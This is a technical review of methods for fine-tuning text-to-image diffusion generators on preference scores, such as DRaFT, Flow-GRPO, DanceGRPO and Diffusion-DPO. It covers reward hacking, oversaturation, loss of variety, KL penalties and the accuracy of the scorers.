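On 45 prompts that each named an animal, DRaFT maximised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a reinforcement learning method. After DRaFT training on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score together, Stable Diffusion almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", up from less than half the time before. But the same generator sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple style. Clark and colleagues relied on scores and example images instead of votes from people, so it is unknown how much improvement people would see.

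LoRA also lets developers adjust the strength of training afterwards. Multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1 produces a generator between the original and the trained version. Clark and colleagues found that this reduced overfitting to the scorer better than stopping early or adding a penalty for moving away from the original generator.

All of these gradient methods need a differentiable reward. A preference scorer is differentiable, but a rule such as "one point if the image shows exactly four giraffes" is not. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, which works around this by training a differentiable network to approximate such a reward. Reinforcement learning does not need a differentiable reward.

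### Reinforcement learning: denoising as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely, which requires the probability of each choice. Xu and colleagues had considered reinforcement learning unsuitable for diffusion models because these models don't give a probability for a finished picture.

Two methods from 2023, Black and colleagues' DDPO and Fan and colleagues' DPOK, get around this by treating each denoising step as a separate action. At every step, the network predicts an average for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the program adds a little random noise to it. The probability of the step then follows from the bell curve:

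log p(next picture | current picture, prompt) = −‖next picture − predicted average‖² / (2σ²) + constant

where σ is the size of the added noise. The reward comes only at the end, when the scorer sees the finished picture. In the simplest version, training follows the gradient

average of [score × sum over steps of the gradient of log p]

If an image scores well, training makes every step that led to it more likely. The method can't separate the steps that improved the image from those that didn't, so it needs many images to average out the effects of chance.

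Reinforcement learning is slower than DRaFT because it gets only one number per image, while DRaFT uses a gradient that shows how to change every part of the image. But that number can come from any source, including an object detector or a person.

DDPO and DPOK worked on small sets of prompts but were hard to scale up. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both became unstable with more than about 100 training prompts. Many newer generators are also difficult to train this way because they use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards a picture and the program follows it without adding randomness. Once the starting noise is fixed, every step is fixed too, so there are no alternative actions to try.

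### Flow-GRPO and group-relative advantages

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts randomness back by adding noise at each step. It corrects the network's direction to compensate, so that the pictures at each noise level have the same overall distribution as before. The program can then calculate the probability of every step, as in DDPO.

The rest of the method comes from GRPO, an algorithm that researchers first developed for language models. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt, and the program converts each image's score into an advantage:

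advantage of image i = (score of i − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four images score 20, 21, 22 and 25. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the steps that produced the fourth image more likely and those that produced the first two less likely.

Subtracting the mean suits preference scorers particularly well, because it removes any constant that a scorer adds to all the scores for one prompt.

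Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores, even when those differences are meaningless. Scores of 27.00, 27.01, 27.02 and 27.05 give the same advantages as the scores above. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) identify this magnification as a cause of reward hacking, in which a generator's score rises while its images don't improve.

The full objective includes two restraints. For each step, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. Training maximises the average of

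min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL

The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range. If ε is 0.1, raising a good step's probability by more than 10% brings no further benefit in that update, which prevents sudden large changes.

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained generator has moved from the original, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving. In Flow-GRPO, the KL for a step is a constant times the squared difference between the directions that the two networks predict. Clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits the total change, which can grow large over many small updates.

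### What the KL penalty changes

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards, only one of which, PickScore, is based on human preferences. Their best-known results come from the other two. Training with a reward that uses an object detector raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%. Training with a reward that counts wrong characters in the image's text raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%.

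This table shows the results on the trained task and on two measures that training didn't use. DeQA is an automatic rating of image quality.

| Trained on | KL penalty | Result on that task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | – | GenEval 63%, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | GenEval 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | GenEval 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | No | PickScore 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
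| PickScore | Yes | PickScore 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval, the penalty prevented a large loss of quality without lowering the final accuracy, though training took longer. An object detector can recognise four giraffes in an ugly picture, so the reward alone did nothing to keep the generator's pictures attractive.

Without the KL penalty, the generator trained on PickScore collapsed into a single style and produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. Every automatic measure in the table still looked fine, because each one scores images individually and can't detect a loss of variety. The KL penalty kept the variety and lowered PickScore by only 0.1 points.

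The PickScore gain is harder to interpret. If PickScore's multiplier is about 100, a rise of 1.59 points predicts that people would prefer the new image 83% of the time. But that prediction relies on PickScore, which the generator was trained to increase. The rise in ImageReward is somewhat better evidence because the training didn't use it, but it isn't independent. Both scorers learned from people's choices between early Stable Diffusion images and may share errors. Having people vote between the old and new images would show more directly which they prefer.

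### DanceGRPO and the gap between scores

Xue and colleagues developed a similar method in the same month and used it on more generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX.1-dev and video generators. They trained on more than 10,000 prompts, far more than DDPO had handled well. All images in a group start from the same noise and differ only in the noise added along the way. When they used several scorers, they calculated a separate advantage for each and added these together, so a scorer with a wide range of values couldn't outweigh the others.

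In one comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.239 on HPSv2.1 before training. After training on that score, it reached 0.241 with the researchers' version of DPO, 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.365 with DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need the scorer's gradient, so reinforcement learning had caught up with gradient-based training such as ReFL, at least on the score used for training.

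Such a large increase is a reason for caution. The trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored clearly higher on HPSv2.1 than FLUX, a much larger and newer generator, which scored 0.304 before any such training. But Stable Diffusion scored 0.521 on GenEval, compared with 0.659 for FLUX, so it was still worse at drawing the right objects.

The results for FLUX show the same problem within one generator:

| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIP score | GenEval |
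|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.224 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.230 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.228 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training the generator on HPSv2.1 alone raised both preference scores but made it follow prompts less accurately. Adding the CLIP score to the reward reversed that loss of accuracy while keeping more than half of the gain in HPSv2.1.

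Xue and colleagues also had artists compare images that FLUX generated from 240 prompts before and after training. The artists consistently preferred the images from the trained version. This supports the claim that the method improves images, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the increase in HPSv2.1 corresponds to something people value.

DanceGRPO leaves out the KL penalty because Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without it. This may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings, though the two seem to conflict. In Liu and colleagues' PickScore experiment, the penalty also made little difference to the scores. Its benefit was in variety, which average scores alone would not show.

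### Diffusion-DPO: learning from pairs without a scorer

Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a scorer. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models.

The idea starts from the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to raise the reward without moving far from the original generator. That problem has an exact solution. The ideal generator makes each image with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two generators:

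reward = β × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for the prompt

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant, because both images in a pair share a prompt. The chance that people prefer A to B then depends only on how much the generator's probability of producing each image has changed since training began. The generator can therefore learn from the same log loss as a scorer, with these changes in place of scores.

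A diffusion model can't easily calculate the probability of a whole picture, so Diffusion-DPO uses its denoising errors instead. It adds the same amount of noise to both images and measures how well the new and original networks predict that noise:

loss = −log sigmoid(κ × [(improvement on the chosen image) − (improvement on the rejected image)])

An improvement is the original network's squared error minus the new network's, and κ is a constant that includes β. Training makes the generator better at denoising images like the chosen one, relative to images like the rejected one.

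This avoids training a scorer and running it on every new image, and the generator doesn't need to produce images during training. Because there is no separate scorer, the generator also can't learn to exploit one network's mistakes.

The method still depends on the labelling rules behind the preference data, and the Bradley-Terry model still doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from indifference. The pairs may also come from older generators, in which case training on them can't correct faults that appear only in the new generator's images. A scorer can at least rate those images, even if its ratings are sometimes wrong.

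The loss also depends only on the difference between the two improvements, so the loss can fall even when the generator gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator has become better at making the images people chose.

Some later versions of DPO generate new pairs during training and label them with a scorer, so the scorer's errors affect training again. Xue and colleagues compared methods using an online version of DPO, so its gain of only 0.002 doesn't show how well Diffusion-DPO works when trained on human choices. They also measured success with HPSv2.1, which favours methods that train directly on that score.

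### Methods in use in 2026

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues, several of whom worked at ByteDance, wrote that production generators relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because earlier reinforcement learning methods had been unstable at scale. Research has since shifted strongly towards GRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (March 2026) describes "explosive growth" in work based on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, including for video, speech and 3D models. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) presents the same loop of generating a group, scoring it and normalising the scores as a general recipe for flow models. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes the use of GRPO with autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece.

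The older approaches remain in use. *FestDPO* adapts DPO to fast generators, and developers can add best-of-n selection to any generator because it needs no training.

Developers also combine several rewards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses PickScore and its own Arena-trained scorer together with rewards for prompt adherence. The FLUX results suggest a reason for adding the prompt-adherence rewards.

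## What goes wrong when a generator is trained hard against a score?

Training a generator against a score can raise the score while the images get worse, even when the scorer agreed well with people on a test set. The test images come from existing generators, so the test mostly measures how accurate the scorer is on the kinds of images those generators often make. If the scorer overrates a rare kind of image, training makes the generator produce more of them.

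The formula behind Diffusion-DPO illustrates how strong this effect can be. It weights each image's original probability by e^(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty. Suppose one image in 10,000 has a fault that adds 3 points to its score, and all other images score the same. The share of faulty images rises to 0.2% with β = 1, to 3.9% with β = 0.5 and to 94% with β = 0.25. Yet a test set of 10,000 images would contain only about one faulty image, so the error would hardly affect the scorer's measured accuracy.

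He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that ImageReward, HPSv3 and similar scorers are accurate only for images like those in their training data. As the generator's training continues, it can start producing images unlike that data, and nobody has compared these new images to check whether the scores are right.

### What different rewards do to the images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small autoregressive generator, on four different rewards:

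- HPS (they cite the paper on HPSv2)
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

One set of experiments used each reward for a planned 3,000 or so steps of reinforcement learning and tracked eight automatic measures. Training on a reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score, but the detector and ORM scores fell, so the images matched the requested objects less well. Training on the detector or on ORM had the opposite effect. PickScore didn't rise consistently in any run, even though it was trained on the same kind of human choices as HPS.

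With HPS as the reward, colours became vivid and then oversaturated, and objects became less accurate. Shortly after step 1,200, the measures collapsed. Training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes built around a single object, with less variety and realism. Adding the detector to HPS made training more stable, but colours were still oversaturated.

Reward hacking occurred in these runs even though they used reinforcement learning rather than gradient methods such as ReFL and DRaFT. Earlier researchers had suspected that those methods were especially prone to it because they use the scorer's gradient directly.

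All four trained generators also produced artifacts, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of artifacts before and after training. The rewards may have caused some of the artifacts or just failed to remove ones that a small generator already made.

Either way, the scorers were poor at detecting them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as having artifacts and the other as free of them. A scorer was right if it gave the clean image the higher score, and a tie counted as half:

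| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

The sampling error is about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, so a generator trained on it could lose points for fixing a malformed hand. ImageReward may do best because its annotators had instructions to look for such faults. UnifiedReward was right on 78% of the pairs whose images it scored differently, but it gave tied scores on nearly half of all pairs, and a tie doesn't reward the generator for producing the clean image.

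Despite all this, the HPS-trained generator beat the untrained one on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, and the image should show mooncakes. The judge is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, not a group of people. The overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics. Hong and colleagues ran the same test on the larger Janus-Pro-7B:

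| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |

HPS training improved the 1B generator on every measure, including realism, but improved the 7B generator only on aesthetics. On a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges, HPS training also raised the 1B model's total score and lowered the 7B model's. This is probably because the weaker 1B model had many obvious faults that HPS could help correct, while the 7B model had fewer. But GPT-4o may also be lenient about artifacts. On EvalAlign, which uses a model trained to judge whether images are faithful to reality, HPS training slightly lowered both generators' scores.

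### The illusory advantage

When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO using HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and call the result an "illusory advantage". Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 give the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

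On HPSv2's scale, a gap of 0.001 predicts that about 52.5% of people would prefer the higher-scoring image. Even between the best and worst of the first four images, the prediction is only 57%. Although these predicted preferences are weak, training makes the same update as it would if the differences were large.

Noise can also easily outweigh small gaps. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.002, two neighbouring images will be in the wrong order 36% of the time. These random errors partly cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias doesn't. If extra saturation always adds 0.002 to the score, it will often decide which of several similar images ranks first. Training on group after group then makes the generator's images more saturated.

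Pref-GRPO, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the scores with win rates. A pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every two images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, an image that beats six of the other seven gets 6/7, or 0.86. The table compares this with training on ordinary scores:

| FLUX.1-dev trained on | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | PickScore |
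|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 | 22.62 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 1.30 | 22.61 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 | 23.02 |

Training on HPSv2 made the generator follow prompts less well, as measured by UniGenBench, even though its ImageReward and PickScore scores both rose. UniGenBench tests prompt adherence on 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of a sample of 400 checks.

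Pref-GRPO scored best on every measure, and its images showed neither the oversaturation nor the dark style. It was also fairly robust to mistakes by the judge. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the comparisons, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. The extra comparisons raised scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

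The fifth row of the table is the best test of their explanation, because it uses the same scorer as the fourth and differs only in converting scores into win rates. The conversion greatly reduced the drift towards dark images but added just 0.7 points on UniGenBench. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1 points, so most of the measured gain came from a better judge.

Win rates don't remove the amplification either. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising these gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again, however similar the images are. But an image with an extreme score no longer gets a larger reward than one that wins narrowly.

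He and colleagues tried the more direct fix of not dividing by the standard deviation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward and used HPSv3 as an independent check. The average HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 before training to 6.73 with the division and 6.91 without it. The division was therefore only a small part of the problem in that experiment, though it might matter more for a preference scorer that gives similar images nearly identical scores.

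### Loss of variety

Scoring images one at a time also does nothing to stop a generator from collapsing into a single style, because the tenth copy of a good picture earns as much as the first. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how one style takes over. If w is the share of a prompt's images in a given style, then during training

rate of change of w = w × (average score of that style − average score of all images)

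Suppose two styles each start with half the images, and one scores 0.1 higher on average. After 50 units of training time, the higher-scoring style makes up 99.3% of the images. The other style would almost disappear even if the difference in score were far too small for people to notice, or if people were evenly split between the two styles.

In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of diversity on FLUX.1-dev. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and calculated each set's Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images the set contains. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and 100 if they are all completely different.

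| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.226 | 5.14 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.243 | 2.82 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.64 |
| Same, with a large variety bonus | 0.235 | 6.41 |

Training on PickScore removed nearly half of the variety. The KL penalty prevented about a third of that loss but also removed more than half of the gain in PickScore. Liu and colleagues reported a better trade-off for Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the penalty preserved the variety and lowered the score by only 0.1 points on a scale a hundred times larger.

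In language models, a common way to preserve variety is to reward the model for keeping its choices random. Tan and colleagues explain why this fails for image generators trained with Flow-GRPO. The amount of noise added at each denoising step is fixed in advance, so the steps stay equally random even as the finished pictures become more alike. They instead reward differences in what the images show, measured with PickScore's own image encoder. With a large bonus for variety, the trained generator's images were more varied than the original generator's and still had a higher PickScore. A smaller bonus kept more of the PickScore gain but less of the variety.

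Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps determines about two thirds of the variety. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps because it divides by the amount of noise, which is largest at the start. They therefore constrain the early steps more than the later ones. They also cluster each prompt's images by similarity and give every image a bonus based on √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of its cluster. With 16 images, this value is 4 for an image unlike any other and 1.33 for each image in a cluster of nine.

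With PickScore or HPSv3 as the main reward, the clustering method produced 13% to 18% more variety at the same quality. One of the variety measures used the same network that formed the clusters, so part of the improvement may be specific to that network.

### KL penalties

Researchers disagree about how much a KL penalty helps. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, it preserved image quality without lowering final GenEval accuracy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports instead that the penalty mainly slows training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar reward hacking.

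The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues tuned it to keep the generator at a small and nearly constant distance from the original. Hacking still occurred on some prompts, as the formula at the start of this section would predict. A stronger penalty limits how much more often the generator produces an overrated image, but the scorer still overrates it.

He and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty over 2,000 steps. Without a penalty, GenEval accuracy reached 94% and the HPSv3 score fell to 6.91. With one, the HPSv3 score rose to 10.17, but GenEval accuracy was only 81%. When *Flow-DPPO* (2026) used several rewards at once, a moderate penalty reduced early hacking of PickScore and HPSv2 without lowering any of the final rewards. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal reward and at equal variety, and found that a KL penalty reduced hacking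 but did less well overall than the paper's own method without a KL penalty.

GARDO, He and colleagues' method, applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch. It picks those that rank much higher under the training reward than under ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, since a large disagreement suggests that the training reward is wrong. From time to time, it replaces the original generator in the penalty with a recent copy of the trained one, so that the penalty doesn't hold back further improvement. A bonus for good images that differ from the rest of their group helps preserve variety.

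With GARDO, GenEval accuracy reached 95%, and the images were more varied than before training. The HPSv3 score was 9.27, close to the original model's 9.70. The main experiments used GenEval and text accuracy as rewards, so they don't show how well GARDO works when the reward is a preference scorer. GARDO also relies on the two other scorers to detect problems, and the aesthetic predictor was right on only 42% of the artifact pairs.

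*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* also describes DDRL, which compares the generator with real data instead of with an earlier version of itself. DDRL penalises the generator if it comes to assign low probability to real pictures, which should stop it from losing the ability to produce whole kinds of image.

### Early stopping

Stopping training before the images get worse is a simple remedy, but the score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising. The number of steps that works in one experiment may not work in another. Oversaturation set in around step 160 for FLUX with HPSv2, while Janus-Pro-1B's measures collapsed after about 1,200 steps. Stopping early also doesn't correct the scorer's errors, so the generator may already have learned some flaws from them by then.

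In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the decision. They gave GPT-4o examples of early, mild damage from each scorer and used it to inspect the generator's images at regular intervals. If it found such damage, the program dropped the scorer responsible, returned to an earlier version of the generator and continued training with the remaining scorers. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the checks made up about 0.4% of the training cost.

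### Combining scorers

Wang and colleagues found that adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised the UniGenBench score from 58.8 to 61.8 and reduced oversaturation but didn't eliminate it. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the 7B generator scored 0.516 on WISE when trained with both HPS and the object detector, compared with 0.451 with HPS alone and 0.469 with the detector alone.

When a generator is trained on several scores at once, the easiest one to raise can dominate the total. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four equally weighted scorers: CLIP, HPS and two newer ones called ICT and HP. The trained generator beat the original on HPS for 83% of prompts, but on each of the other three for only 47% to 52%. Changing the weights made little difference.

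Combining scorers also can't correct an error they share. HPS and DeQA both did about as well as guessing on the artifact pairs, so training a generator on their combined score would do little to reduce artifacts.

The same applies to scorers used only as a check. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which changes how training clips large updates, measures hacking with a "gold score" that combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. When the generator was trained on GenEval, the new clipping raised the gold score from 0.84 to 0.89 at about the same GenEval accuracy. This is evidence of better images, but only in qualities those three scorers can detect.

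### Penalising artifacts

ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues developed, targets the shared error directly. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the score:

score = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes))

The researchers used about 200 labelled images to improve the question, without retraining the model. A program tested a version of the question, collected the images the model got wrong, had a language model suggest rewrites and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements.

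ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the 202 pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test pairs, so the 80% figure may be too high if they used some of the same images to choose the question.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised the 1B generator's realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 and lowered its aesthetics from 0.612 to 0.547. For the 7B generator, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661 and aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582. The 7B generator's overall score rose to 0.488, better than before any training. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colours. If they are right, people might not see the change as a loss.

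All of these benchmarks use AI judges, so they don't show whether people would see the same improvement. ArtifactReward was also wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs. Like the other scorers, it is a fixed network, so a generator trained on it for long enough might learn to produce artifacts that it doesn't detect.

### A target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that hacking also comes from pushing every prompt towards the same target. Some prompts allow higher scores than others. A sunset over mountains might reach a score that no good picture of a plain grey office could. The usual loss is

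loss = C − weighted sum of the scores

where C is the same for every prompt. Because C is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient. In practice, training pushes every score up without limit, and once an honest picture of the office can't score any higher, only a flaw in the scorer can raise the score further.

The PG-OT method estimates the scores achievable for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and PG-OT keeps those on the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image scores at least as well on every scorer and better on at least one. With two scorers, images that score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6) can both be on it, but one that scores (0.4, 0.5) can't, because the second image beats it on both. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards the frontier, matching them to frontier scores in a way that keeps the total distance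 small.

The GPT-4o check described above removes scorers that cause damage. In this experiment, it left ICT and HP. Training continues with these two, and the targets now come from the best images the generator has made so far. The targets can therefore rise again, so the method depends on the remaining scorers being reliable. Ba and colleagues report that ICT and HP predict human choices with 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS. But one of the two test sets came from the same earlier project as ICT, which may have given ICT an advantage.

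PG-OT improved all four scores at once on 17.1% of prompts, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative. Ten people compared its images with those from other versions of the same generator. They preferred PG-OT to the original generator 76% of the time, to training on HPS alone 74%, to training on HP alone 61%, and to training on a weighted combination of all four scorers 80%. The weighted combination did no better against PG-OT than the original generator did, so there is no sign that people would prefer its images to the original's.

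The study used 300 prompts, but the published percentages all match whole numbers out of 93. If each percentage comes from 93 comparisons, its sampling error is 4 to 5 points. PG-OT's lead over the original generator is far larger than that, but its lead over training on HP alone is less certain.

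## Do the scores hold across styles and unusual requests?

A scorer can be accurate overall but do badly on one kind of picture, such as watercolours or logos. The HPSv2 and HPSv3 papers sort their benchmark prompts by style or subject, but they use the categories to compare generators, not to check the scorers.

### What the developers tested

Wu and colleagues divided HPSv2's 3,200 benchmark prompts equally among animation, concept art, painting and photos, and reported each generator's average score for each style. DeepFloyd-XL ties for second of 20 generators on photos but ranks ninth on concept art. It may really be better at photos, or HPSv2 may underrate its concept art. We can't tell which from the table, because it contains no human choices.

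Ma and colleagues used twelve categories with 1,000 prompts each, including characters, food, arts and design. HPSv3 gives the generator Kolors an average of 11.79 on characters and 9.87 on design. Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so this gap doesn't show that Kolors is worse at design. Ma and colleagues plotted how much annotators agreed in each category, but reported HPSv3's accuracy only for whole test sets.

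For HPSv2, the closest thing to a breakdown by style is its accuracy for each pair of image sources. When one image was an everyday photograph, accuracy ranged from 74% against DALL-E 2 to 96% against GLIDE. That range probably reflects the gap in quality between the photographs and each model's images more than how well HPSv2 judges photographs.

*DyCoRM* (2026) presents a scorer that compares images on many separate criteria, and reports its accuracy by subject. The scorer was right on 6 of 14 pictures of people, 4 of 5 fantasy scenes and 1 of 4 landscapes. But these results come from 28 cases selected for a case study, not sampled at random, and one more mistake on fantasy scenes would lower accuracy there from 80% to 60%.

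Wu and colleagues note that their data overlooks logos and graphic design, which people judge by different criteria. A logo has to be recognisable at a small size and often consists of a few flat shapes, so a scorer trained largely on detailed illustrations may rate logos inaccurately. HPSv3's data includes design, but the annotators judged it with the same general instructions as everything else.

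Researchers have begun to treat graphic design separately. *PosterReward* (2026) presents a scorer for it, and *TASTE* (2026) presents a preference dataset labelled by designers. *DesignTaste* (2026) compares generated designs with award-winning ones on five dimensions, because an overall preference score doesn't show whether people liked the idea, the layout or something else.

### Do scorers mark down detail?

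Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low scores to detailed, attractive images. They divide the information in an image into the part it shares with the prompt and everything extra, such as texture, atmosphere and background. They then approximate CLIP's similarity as

similarity ≈ shared / √(prompt × (shared + extra))

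where "prompt" is the amount of information in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image that shows 9 of them and adds 3 of its own gets 9 / √(10 × 12), or 0.82. A richer image that shows all 10 and adds 15 gets 10 / √(10 × 25), or 0.63, although it follows the prompt more completely.

This is only a rough model, since CLIP compares learned vectors and doesn't measure information. Preference training could also lead a scorer to reward the extra detail. To check, Ba and colleagues took 800 prompts, had a language model add suitable details, and gave both versions to six generators. CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all gave the detailed images lower average scores for every generator. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, gave them higher scores.

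The direction is consistent, but the effect is small. For the five generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward's average fell by 0.015 to 0.083 points, which means that between 50.4% and 52.1% of people would be expected to prefer the plainer image. Ba and colleagues didn't ask people which of these images they preferred. Someone who typed a short prompt might reasonably prefer the plain image if the detailed one adds things they didn't want.

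Their alternative, the Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score, is meant to measure only how much of the prompt appears in the image:

ICT = shared / prompt

The two images in the example would get 0.9 and 1.0, and the extra detail would cost nothing.

Nobody can measure these quantities directly, so Ba and colleagues trained CLIP on labels that approximate them. Each training example has three images. Two are a rejected and a chosen image from Pick-a-Pic, and the third is a new image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a more detailed version of the prompt. The new image always gets a label of 1. The chosen image gets

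label = min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold for a good match, and the rejected image can't get a higher label than the chosen one. A second scorer, HP, sees only the image and learns to rank the new image first and the rejected one last. Multiplying the two scores gives ICT-HP.

The table shows how often each scorer ranked two of the three images in the intended order, in percent:

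| Scorer | Chosen over rejected | New over chosen | New over rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 | 100 | 88.8 |

ICT-HP has the best average, but only the first column records human choices, and there PickScore beats it by more than 8 points. In the other two columns, the researchers defined the new image as the right answer. All the new images come from one generator, so a scorer could reach 100% on those columns by learning to recognise that generator's style. ICT and HP alone average 87.6% and 88.5%, which match the 88% accuracy the PG-OT study later reported for them, so that figure shouldn't be read as agreement with people.

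The table also weakens the original complaint. PickScore and HPSv2 scored the new, detailed image higher than the older chosen image more than 70% of the time. Any penalty for detail was usually too small to outweigh the other advantages of an image from a newer generator.

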